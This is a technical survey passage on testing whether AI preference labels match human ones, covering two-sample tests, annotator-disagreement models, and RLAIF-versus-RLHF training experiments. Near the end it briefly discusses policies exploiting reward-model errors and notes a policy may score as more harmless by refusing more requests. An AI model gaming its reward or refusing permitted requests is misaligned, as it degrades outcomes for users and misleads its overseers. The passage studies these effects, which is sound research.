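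The one-label result is a case of a more general problem. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) studies tests of whether an outcome has the same distribution in two groups once other variables are held fixed. If those variables are continuous, so that no value repeats, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% in every case can't detect any difference more than 5% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that testing is possible when values do repeat. For preference labels, the variable held fixed is the response pair, so a researcher must either label the same pairs again or assume that similar pairs have similar choice probabilities.

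Repeated labels from different people still can't distinguish the indifferent and divided pools described earlier, because both pools have the same choice probabilities. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that asking the same person twice about the same pair does distinguish them. In the indifferent pool, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while in the divided pool they never contradict themselves.

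### Which data sets have repeated labels

Most preference data can't support the two-sample test. PRISM, a large collection of conversations with chatbots, has one participant per conversation, so *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) could not use it to compare annotator pools. HelpSteer2 collected several ratings per response but published only their aggregate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which studied divided preferences, discarded most of the comparisons in one of its data sets because they had only one labeller.

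MultiPref has the minimum number of labels, two from crowd workers and two from experts on each of 10,461 response pairs. Jha found that the pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs on which each pool was unanimous. Two identical pools would also do so on about 9% of their unanimous pairs if everyone picked the more popular response with a probability of 82%, so this figure alone doesn't show that the pools have different choice probabilities. The two-sample test accounts for this by counting the pairs on which both pools split. However, it assumes that there are no ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties, at least among the pairs short enough for its experiments. Dropping the ties would leave many pairs with too few labels.

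### How many labels the test needs

Rastogi and colleagues showed that their test works when k is at least 2 and

ε² ≥ c/(kd),

where c is a constant. For a list of n response pairs, this means that k must be at least on the order of 1/(ε²√n). With four times as many pairs, the test needs half as many labels on each. Estimating every choice probability to within ε would take on the order of log(d)/ε² labels per pair, so it is much easier to learn that two sources differ somewhere than to learn where.

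The table gives approximate sample sizes for 80% power at the 5% level. These sizes apply when all the choice probabilities are near 50% and the sources differ by 10 percentage points on every pair, in directions that vary unpredictably.

| Labels per pair from each source | Pairs needed | Total labels from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 370 | 3,700 |
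| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

Collecting many labels on each of a few pairs is therefore cheaper than collecting two labels on each of many pairs. But 100 pairs cover few kinds of prompt, so ten labels on each of several hundred pairs is probably a better compromise.

Suppose each source has an underlying ranking of the items, and the higher-ranked item wins at least half the time. Rastogi and colleagues proved that even then, no test can improve on the rate above by more than a constant factor. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best lower bound they proved is ε² > c/(kd^(3/2)), so a better test may exist, but they did not find one.

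### Ratings, sushi and football

Rastogi and colleagues first applied the test to whether crowd workers who compare two items directly make the same choices as those who rate each item separately. Workers did one or the other in six tasks, which yielded 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from ratings. The test rejected the hypothesis that the two sources had equal choice probabilities (p = 0.003).

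Among the separate tasks, only guessing ages from photographs gave a significant result (p = 0.001). The p-values were 0.08 for judging advertising taglines, 0.19 for search results, and above 0.5 for spelling mistakes, distances and piano notes. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the format matters more when the task is more subjective. These p-values are weak evidence for that, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. The p-values may also be too small, because Rastogi and colleagues shuffled comparisons individually even though several came from the same worker's ratings.

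Later work on language models also found that format affects preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and direct comparisons disagreed on about 60% of preferences, for both people and AI labellers. Ties probably account for part of this, since people called 31% of pairs equal when comparing them and 41% when rating them. Jha changed only the output format of an AI judge, from a structured JSON object to a single token, and the judge gave the same answer on 47% of 500 pairs. Comparing human choices with preferences derived from AI scores therefore tests the format as well as the source.

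The researchers also applied the test to two surveys of sushi preferences. In one, 5,000 people ranked the same ten types of sushi, and in the other, 5,000 people each ranked ten types out of 100. In both surveys, the test found differences between men and women, between people above and below 30, and between people from eastern and western Japan, whether grouped by current or childhood home. With thousands of respondents, the test can detect even small differences, so a developer also needs an estimate of their size, such as (H + M)/2 − C with an interval.

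Small samples cause the opposite problem. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the relative strength of football teams in four European leagues had changed between two seasons and got a p-value of 0.971. But after they removed draws, each pair of teams had only about 1.5 matches per season, so the test had little chance of detecting a change.

### Comparing fitted coefficients

A researcher with one label per pair can still compare sources by assuming that the same few features influence every choice. In a Bradley-Terry model with features,

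P(first response preferred) = σ(w₁f₁ + … + w_m f_m),

where each f is the difference between the two responses in one feature, such as length or the number of citations, and each w is a coefficient that says how much the feature counts. The researcher fits the model to each source separately and then to all the labels together. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood for A + log-likelihood for B − log-likelihood for the pooled fit).

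If the sources have the same coefficients, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom.

For example, in 1,000 pairs where exactly one response contains a bulleted list, people might choose the response with the list 520 times and an AI labeller might choose it 580 times. The coefficients are then 0.08 and 0.32, the statistic is 7.3, and the p-value is 0.007. One label per pair is enough here because the researcher is comparing two coefficients instead of 1,000 pairs of probabilities.

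The researcher can also fit a score for each response, but this helps only if each response appears in several comparisons. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and the model describes all 45 choice probabilities with nine score differences. With two responses per prompt, the model has one score difference for each choice probability, so it doesn't restrict the probabilities and the one-label result still applies. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) shows that a rescaled version of the statistic follows a normal distribution when the number of scores is large.

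Another option is to give a score to each model that wrote the responses. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI systems for data analysis, fits one leaderboard to human votes and one to each of three AI judges' votes on the same 500 comparisons, then calculates the correlation between the rankings. This is a useful description but not a test, and matching rankings are weak evidence of matching labels. In Jha's study, experts and crowd workers ranked six models identically, but Jha estimated that with ten models in the same range of quality, switching between the two groups would change the ranking 86% of the time.

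A likelihood-ratio test can miss any difference that its features don't capture. If it uses fitted scores, it also misses differences that don't change each response's total wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that fitted scores make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so they depend only on those totals. The test therefore could not tell apart panels P and Q in the earlier example, even though their majorities are opposite on two of the three pairs.

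The test can also reject equality when the difference is harmless. For example, if one source's coefficients are exactly double the other's, the developer can offset the difference by changing β. Highly consistent AI labellers can also make the fit fail, because if a response wins every comparison, no finite score can make its expected wins equal its actual wins.

### Training a classifier to identify the source

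A classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to list as features. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the general method. For preference labels, the researcher trains a classifier to predict the source of a label from the prompt, the two responses and the label, then measures its accuracy on pairs held out of training. If the sources have equal choice probabilities on the same pairs, the expected accuracy is 50%. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the accuracy then has a variance of about 1/(4n), where n is the number of held-out labels. With 2,000 held-out labels, an accuracy above 51.8% is significant.

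When both sources give a pair the same label, the classifier sees the same input twice and makes the same guess, so it is right exactly once. Only disagreements can raise its accuracy above 50%, just as only disagreements affect the result of McNemar's test. But the researcher doesn't have to name length or any other attribute beforehand, because the classifier can learn which kinds of disagreement are typical of each source.

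Even a large difference between the sources can leave the classifier's accuracy close to 50%. Lee and colleagues show how the best possible accuracy depends on the distance between the two distributions. When both sources label the same pairs, this maximum is 50% plus half the average absolute difference in choice probability, so a 10-point difference on every pair allows an accuracy of at most 55%. If the sources labelled different pairs, the classifier could also tell them apart by topic. Lee and colleagues correct for this by weighting the labels so that both sets cover the same mix of pairs, which works only if the researcher can estimate the weights well.

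Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained classifiers to distinguish AI judgements from human ones, so as to catch people who secretly use AI to write reviews or label data. Their best classifier on HelpSteer3, a data set of human preferences between chatbot responses, used measured features such as length, readability and sentence complexity. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64% for single judgements and 85% for groups of 16 from one source.

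Much of that success came from differences in how people and models used the rating scale. HelpSteer3 records the strength of each preference, from −3 to 3. When Li and colleagues kept only which response won, F1 fell from 73% to 58%. Mixing several AI judges also made detection harder, lowering F1 on HelpSteer2 from nearly 100% to 67%.

The choice of classifier made a large difference. With groups of four HelpSteer3 judgements, RoBERTa, a small language model that read the responses directly, had an F1 of 50%, while the best feature-based classifier reached 74%. A researcher who tried only RoBERTa might have concluded that the sources matched. Yet RoBERTa gave a randomly chosen AI group a higher score than a randomly chosen human group 63% of the time, so its probabilities contained information missing from its yes-or-no guesses. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai,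 Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the probabilities directly, which approximates a likelihood-ratio test.

With any statistic, the classifier can detect a difference only by finding a pattern that carries over to new pairs. If an AI labeller's fixed errors follow no such pattern, the classifier's accuracy will stay at 50% however much data it has, although repeated labels for the same pairs would still reveal the difference.

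### From a test of difference to a limit on its size

The two-sample, likelihood-ratio and classifier tests all have equality as their null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not show equivalence. With repeated labels, the researcher can instead test the null hypothesis that the sources differ by at least a chosen margin. If the margin is a root-mean-square difference of 10 points, the researcher concludes that the sources are equivalent if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for (H + M)/2 − C is below 0.01. When the sources are identical, an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion requires about as many labels as the table of sample sizes shows, or somewhat fewer.

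Comparing coefficients can establish equivalence only for the features in the model. A classifier with 50% accuracy sets no limit on how much the two sources differ, because a better classifier might still distinguish them.

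## Modelling disagreement between annotators and groups

A two-sample test can show that two sources have different choice probabilities, but not why. The annotators in one pool may be more careless, have different tastes, or read the instructions differently. A developer would usually want to remove careless errors but might want to keep differences in taste, so it helps to model where the disagreement comes from.

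### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known model of annotators assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Each annotator has an error table, or confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label. The model also assumes that annotators' errors on an item are independent of one another. In the notation of *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), slightly simplified,

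P(true label is c | all answers) ∝ π_c × ∏_m h_m(k_m | c),

where π_c is the share of items whose true label is c, and h_m(k_m | c) is the probability that annotator m gives the answer k_m when the true label is c.

For example, suppose that the longer response is truly better in half of all pairs and that three annotators have these error tables:

| Annotator | Chooses the longer response when it is better | Chooses the longer response when it is worse |
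|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% |
| Chloe | 90% | 60% |

On one pair, Ana chooses the shorter response while Ben and Chloe choose the longer. The probability of these answers is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if the longer response is better and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 if the shorter one is. The shorter response is therefore better with a probability of 0.324/0.405, or 80%, even though two of the three annotators chose the longer one. Ben and Chloe often choose the longer response even when the shorter one is better, so their votes are weak evidence.

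Nobody knows the error tables in advance, so the usual method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each person's error table from it. It then uses the tables to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model for combining the labels that several language models with different biases give to the same items.

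The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for AI labellers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a majority vote among nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of items, compared with the 99.99% predicted under independence. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to such a panel would greatly overestimate the probability that its answers are right.

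### When a pair has no true label

A bigger problem is that a preference pair may have no true label. In a pool of ten people, six might always prefer the more detailed response and four the less detailed one. If the method starts with the majority vote, it will estimate that the six are always right and the four always wrong, and further steps will not change this estimate. A developer who trained on the estimated labels would leave out the smaller group's preferences.

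Modelling item difficulty doesn't solve this. The original model ignores difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. A later model, GLAD, sets the probability that annotator m is right about item i to σ(α_m β_i), where α_m is the annotator's ability and β_i is how easy the item is. If people's tastes split evenly on a pair, GLAD will treat it as a hard question with a hidden answer, even if every person found the choice easy.

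Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how often and why people disagree about chatbot responses. Excluding cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then classified the causes of 50 of these disagreements from each data set, allowing more than one cause per disagreement.

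| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the examples, and almost any two responses differ in some way that could explain a disagreement. To show that the preferences are stable, a researcher would have to ask the same people again.

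### Why matching the majority can fail

Suppose a pool of human annotators splits 60 to 40 on every pair, and an AI labeller always picks the majority label. The two sources have the same majority label on every pair, but their choice probabilities differ by 40 percentage points. The table compares this labeller with three others. One column gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), of the AI labeller's distribution q from the human distribution p.

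| AI labeller's probability of choosing the popular response | Majority label | Difference in choice probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Same | 40 points | Infinite |
| 90% | Same | 30 points | 0.31 |
| 50% | None | 10 points | 0.02 |
| 40% | Opposite | 20 points | 0.08 |

By either measure, a labeller whose majority answer is the opposite of the pool's on every pair is closer to the pool than one that always gives the pool's majority answer. The KL divergence is infinite in the first row because the AI labeller assigns zero probability to an answer that 40% of people choose. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains AI judges to reduce this divergence, so that they learn the whole human distribution instead of one label per item.

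The effect on the trained model depends on β. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the best policy gives the popular response 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Labels from the AI labeller would push the policy towards 100% in both cases. These labels can also change how a reward model ranks several responses, as in the example of responses a, b and c.

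Measured distances also include sampling error. If five people label each pair and the choice probability is always 60%, the observed share will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average. An AI labeller that gave the exact probability would still appear about 17 points off. Researchers therefore need either many labels per pair or a formula that removes this error, such as (H + M)/2 − C.

### Do AI labellers reproduce human disagreement?

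*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* measures this using the average absolute difference between predicted and observed choice probabilities, and the correlation between predicted and observed variance, p(1 − p). The correlation shows whether a model identifies which items divide people. Both measures are necessary. For example, if people choose the first response 20% of the time and a model predicts 80%, its variance is correct but its predicted preference is wrong.

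The researchers tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, hate speech and emotion data. Asking a model what percentage of people would choose an answer predicted disagreement better than sampling its own answer ten times, with a smaller average error in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. A developer who wants AI labels with human-like variation could therefore ask for percentages and draw labels at random in those proportions.

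But the percentages were inaccurate. On random HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation for variance averaged only 0.14 to 0.18 when the prompt contained no examples. On pairs that strongly divided people, DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which had been trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, were off by 24 points on average. Comparable models without that training were off by 20 points when they reasoned step by step. These divided pairs all had a minority share between one-third and one-half, so always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 17 points, less than the average error of either group of models.

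Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with an AI judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those where people agreed. It also favoured certain kinds of response on divided pairs. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a sensitive request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

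More recent evidence is also mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work by Kulmizev and colleagues (2026), who found that AI annotations only partly match human disagreement, to a degree that varies by model. Describing the annotator to the model doesn't always help. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), models predicted an annotator's ratings from that person's demographic profile. On safety ratings from 1 to 3, OLMo-2-13B was off by 0.88 on average, while random guesses were off by 0.85.

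The human distribution has to come from people who haven't seen AI suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 350 crowd workers and 7,000 annotations. Workers who saw AI suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. AI models scored higher when the researchers used those labels as the human standard.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

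Developers usually pool labels and leave who gave them out of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from that input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, or the day of the week. If u(a, z) is the value of response a in context z, the probability that a is chosen over b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

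Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so they each lose 1 unit when the chatbot mentions them. The other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grants gains users 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average, but 80% of labels favour leaving them out. The labels would be the same if low-income students gained only 0.1 units. They proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the ranking by average value.

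A reward model instead learns to rank responses by Borda count, or average choice probability. The researchers showed that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in each person's own ranking. A low-income student can rank the grant information first, but the percentile doesn't show how much the student needs it. Pooling is less of a problem when disagreement resembles random noise. If variation around the average value has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses, the Borda count gives the same ranking as the average value under mild conditions.

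Hidden context also means that two pools can differ simply because of who was recruited. In the grant example, a pool with equal numbers of high- and low-income users would split 50 to 50 instead of 80 to 20, even though each kind of user would choose as before. A developer who had recorded incomes could correct for this by reweighting the labels, but this is impossible with anonymous labels.

When a developer mixes labels from two sources, the source becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and calculated the share of variation in scores that the prompt and response explain. This share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two combined. A similar fall after mixing human and AI labels would suggest that the two sources apply different standards.

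Such models are still poor at identifying individual pairs that divide people. When Zhang and colleagues tested this mean-and-variance method on MultiPref, it gave a divisive pair a higher disagreement score than another pair only 55% of the time. Their own version, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, did so 62% of the time. Ordinary reward models did no better than chance.

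### Annotator and group effects

If the data include annotator identities, a researcher can model the differences between people directly. For preference labels coded by length, a simple version is

logit P(person j chooses the longer response in pair i) = b_i + a_j + g_k + d_ik,

where the logit of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. Here b_i is the general appeal of the longer response in pair i, a_j is person j's own taste for length, g_k is the average taste of that person's group, and d_ik is any extra effect of the group on this particular pair. With left/right coding and random order, a_j and g_k would measure only position bias.

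A multilevel model estimates all the groups together and pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. Suppose that, on a given pair, groups' true choice probabilities typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points, and one group's observed rate differs by 20. The model will estimate a difference of about 1 point if the group has 7 members and about 9 points if it has 75.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied multilevel models to safety ratings of 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated by 60 to 104 people from the United States and India. The effects of race, gender and age on the ratings depended on one another and on the content of the conversation. A single average for women or for young people would hide some of these differences.

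Average differences between broad demographic groups are often small. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), the probability that a woman gave an image a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with people on four tasks and found no consistent bias towards any gender, race or level of education. But *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports that models agreed more with White people than with Black people about offensive language, and notes that earlier studies, mostly of single data sets, contradict one another. A developer therefore can't rely on a result from another data set to show that group differences are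 present or absent in their own.

Individual differences seem to matter more than demographics. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models predicted the distribution of ratings on divisive items most accurately when given each annotator's ID, which let them learn that person's habits. So two pools with the same mix of ages, genders and races could still give different labels.

### Differential item functioning

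In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning if two groups with the same overall ability answer it correctly at different rates. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes one way to check for this, which is to estimate each question's difficulty separately in the two groups, put the estimates on a common scale, and test whether they are equal. The effect is called uniform if the gap between the groups is the same number of logits at every level of ability.

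For preference labels, an overall tendency, such as a preference for longer responses, can replace ability. Suppose people and an AI labeller both choose the longer response in 60% of all pairs, but on medical questions people choose it 50% of the time and the AI labeller 75% of the time. McNemar's test on the full set of pairs would miss this gap of 1.1 logits because the totals match. In the model above, the gap corresponds to a large d_ik for the medical pairs.

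*P1SCO* (2026) uses the same idea to compare how men and women label the social meaning of online posts. Men assigned more labels per post, so the researchers controlled for the number of labels before comparing which ones each group chose. The groups still differed, and women often chose "other" where men chose "status", for instance.

The method can't detect a difference that affects every item equally. If an AI labeller favoured length by an extra 0.5 logits on every pair, putting the labels on a common scale would remove the shift, so a researcher also has to compare overall tendencies. An AI labeller with one fixed prompt is more like a single test-taker than a group, so the researcher needs repeated labels and enough pairs of each type.

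Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend this kind of analysis for finding annotators who understand the criteria differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem. If they misread the instructions, the developer should rewrite the instructions, but if they want different things from a chatbot, clearer instructions would only hide that. Either could explain a difference on particular items, so the researcher may have to interview the annotators to find out which it is.

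### Thirteen groups in DICES-350

AltRA-Test checks whether adding AI labels lowers agreement within a human panel by more than a set margin. The panels can also come from a single group. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, in which the same 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They sorted the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race.

Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool, each with its best prompt.

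| Model | Whole pool | Groups passed | Groups failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Pass | 13 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pass | 12 | Latinx |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Pass | 12 | Latinx |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Pass | 10 | Latinx and two others |

A test on the whole pool can miss this kind of failure because larger groups supply more of the labels. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool with two groups that had different correct answers. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. When one group was much larger than the other, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer random errors than people did.

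The researchers say that the group tests show a misalignment with Latinx annotators. The evidence for this is weak, because every failure was narrow, and failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that the loss exceeds the margin. The Latinx group also had the highest internal agreement, with an alpha of 0.25. Even with the margin subtracted, a mixed panel needed an alpha above about 0.18 to pass in that group, but only above about 0.05 among White annotators, whose own alpha was 0.14. A model that agreed equally often with members of every group would therefore have been most likely to fail in the Latinx group.

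### Small groups and many tests

The groups in DICES-350 ranged from 7 to 75 people. If a group's choice probability on an item is 50%, the 95% margin of error for a random sample is about 37 percentage points with 7 people, 21 with the 22 Latinx annotators, and 11 with 75. Averaging over hundreds of conversations makes the result more precise for those particular annotators, but it doesn't make them more representative of the wider population they belong to. A pass in the smallest group therefore applies only to the seven people in it.

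The correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. A developer who requires a model to pass in all 13 groups needs no correction, because a model unacceptable for one group has at most about a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But good models will often fail this requirement. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 25% chance of passing all 13. Overlapping groups make the tests less independent, which usually raises that chance.

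A developer who instead searches the results for groups in which the model passes does need a correction, like one who tries many prompts or models. With 13 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 49%. It is better to name the important groups in advance and recruit enough people from each. Combined categories, such as young Latinx women, make both problems worse because they produce more groups with fewer people in each.

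### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person

Group analysis assumes that people have reasonably stable preferences. Repeated questions, which can distinguish the indifferent pool from the divided one, also measure how stable preferences are. Let W be the chance that one person gives the same label twice, with H again the chance that two people agree. If the two answers are independent given the person's own choice probability, then

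(W − H)/2 = the average variance between people's choice probabilities.

Each pool in the table splits 60 to 40 on every pair.

| Pool | W | H | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the popular response 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 0 points |
| Half choose it 80% of the time and half 40% | 60% | 52% | 20 points |
| 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do | 100% | 52% | 49 points |

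All the disagreement in the first pool is inconsistency within each person, and all the disagreement in the last is between people.

Repeated questions are rare in preference data, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two collections of ratings for cases in which one person had rated the same or similar text more than once. In one collection, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points on a scale from 1 to 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common inconsistency is.

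PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, gives a better idea of how often people rate equivalent prompts differently. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

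Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so their inconsistency didn't average out. They also report that filtering shifted average ratings by 13 points, but in their analysis 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that.

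It is also uncertain whether the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour people with extreme views. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, and the number reversed that way would be a useful baseline. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

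The timing of the repeated question matters too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that labels may shift with the annotator's state rather than vary randomly around a stable preference. For example, if tired annotators favour shorter responses, asking twice within an hour would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Spacing the repeats over several days would help, but the researcher needs to record annotator identities and times. Many data sets include times, but identities are less reliably available.

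A developer comparing human labellers with an AI labeller has to decide on any consistency filter before seeing the results. Filtering only the human labels changes the standard the AI labeller has to meet. An AI labeller that matches the filtered pool may not match the people whose labels trained the existing model.

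## Experiments that train the same model on each source

Comparing labels can show that two sources differ, but not how much the difference changes the trained model. To find out, a developer can train the same model on each source and compare the resulting policies. The main difficulty is that two policies will differ somewhat even when their labels come from the same source.

### How to design the comparison

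In the cleanest design, both sources label the same response pairs. The developer then runs the same pipeline on each set of labels, with the same starting model, reward-model settings, β, number of training steps and stopping rule. The developer repeats this several times per source, with a new random seed and ideally a fresh set of labels each time.

The experiment also needs a control that trains on two independent sets of labels from the same source, such as two samples of people from one annotator pool. Without it, the developer can't tell whether a gap between human-trained and AI-trained policies is unusual. The spread between individual human-trained policies is a sensible basis for the margin, but the difference between the averages of two human-trained groups is a poor one, for the same reason that a difference between two human groups was in the Statistical Turing Test.

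The training run is the unit of analysis. Suppose each policy's score is its win rate against a common reference model, measured on enough prompts that measurement error is negligible. If the scores of policies trained on the same source have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference in mean score between two sources with m runs each has a standard error of 2√(2/m) percentage points.

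| Runs per source | Standard error | 90% interval | Largest observed difference that passes a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | Unknown | None |
| 2 | 2.0 | ±5.8 | None |
| 3 | 1.6 | ±3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | ±2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | ±1.6 | 3.4 |

The intervals are wide for small m because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from the runs. With one run per source, the developer cannot estimate it, no matter how many prompts they test.

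### RLAIF vs. RLHF

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained small PaLM 2 models on either human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. People then judged the trained models' responses. The paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), first appeared in 2023 and takes its title partly from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

| Outcome | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
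|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Reply rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The paper calls the policies "equally preferred", which it defines as a win rate not significantly different from 50%. This means only that the test did not find a difference, so it matters how large a difference the sample could rule out.

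The paper reports about 2,000 sets of responses in total, each judged by three people, but not how many belong to each comparison. It gives a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between win rates of 71% and 68%, which implies roughly 1,500 ratings per win rate, or 500 prompts with three ratings each. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number of ratings per win rate could be between about 900 and 3,500.

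With 1,500 independent ratings, the 90% interval for the summary result would run from 47.9% to 52.1%. If the three raters always agreed, there would be only 500 independent results, and the interval would run from 46.3% to 53.7%. Either way, the study could exclude a 5-point difference in win rate. That is about a fifth of the 23 points by which the human-trained policy's win rate against the starting model exceeded 50%. For helpful replies, the interval would be 49.9% to 54.1% in the first case and 48.3% to 55.7% in the second, so the study could exclude a 5-point difference in the first case but not the second.

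These intervals account only for variation in prompts and raters. The paper describes no repeated training runs, so the result seems to rest on one policy per source. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a summarisation policy trained with the same AI labelling prompt beat the starting model 67% of the time instead of 71%. That 4-point gap may come from retraining or from a new set of ratings, but it is larger than the 2-point gap between human and AI labels.

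Adjusting for length also weakens the case for equivalence. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer ones. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, the AI-trained policy's win rate against the human-trained one fell from 50% to 47%. With 500 independent comparisons, the confidence interval would extend down to about 43%, which is outside a 5-point margin around 50%.

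The two pipelines also differed in ways other than the source of the labels. For summaries, the AI-label reward model started from a model already fine-tuned on the task, while the human-label one started from a more general model. The AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, while each human label was a single choice. These differences make it harder to attribute the result to the labels, though they are reasonable ways to get the best from each source.

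On harmlessness, the two sources were not interchangeable. If people rated about 500 replies from each policy, the 90% interval for the 12-point difference would run from about 8 to 16 points, so AI labels would pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test. The higher harmless rate may not mean better answers, because a policy that refused more requests would also get a higher rate.

### AI labels that are too consistent

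Policies trained on human labels can suffer from reward over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising during training, but people eventually like the responses less because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, reproduced this only when the simulated labels had added variability. Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt produced no over-optimisation. A developer who used those labels to choose the length of training would therefore train for too long on human ones.

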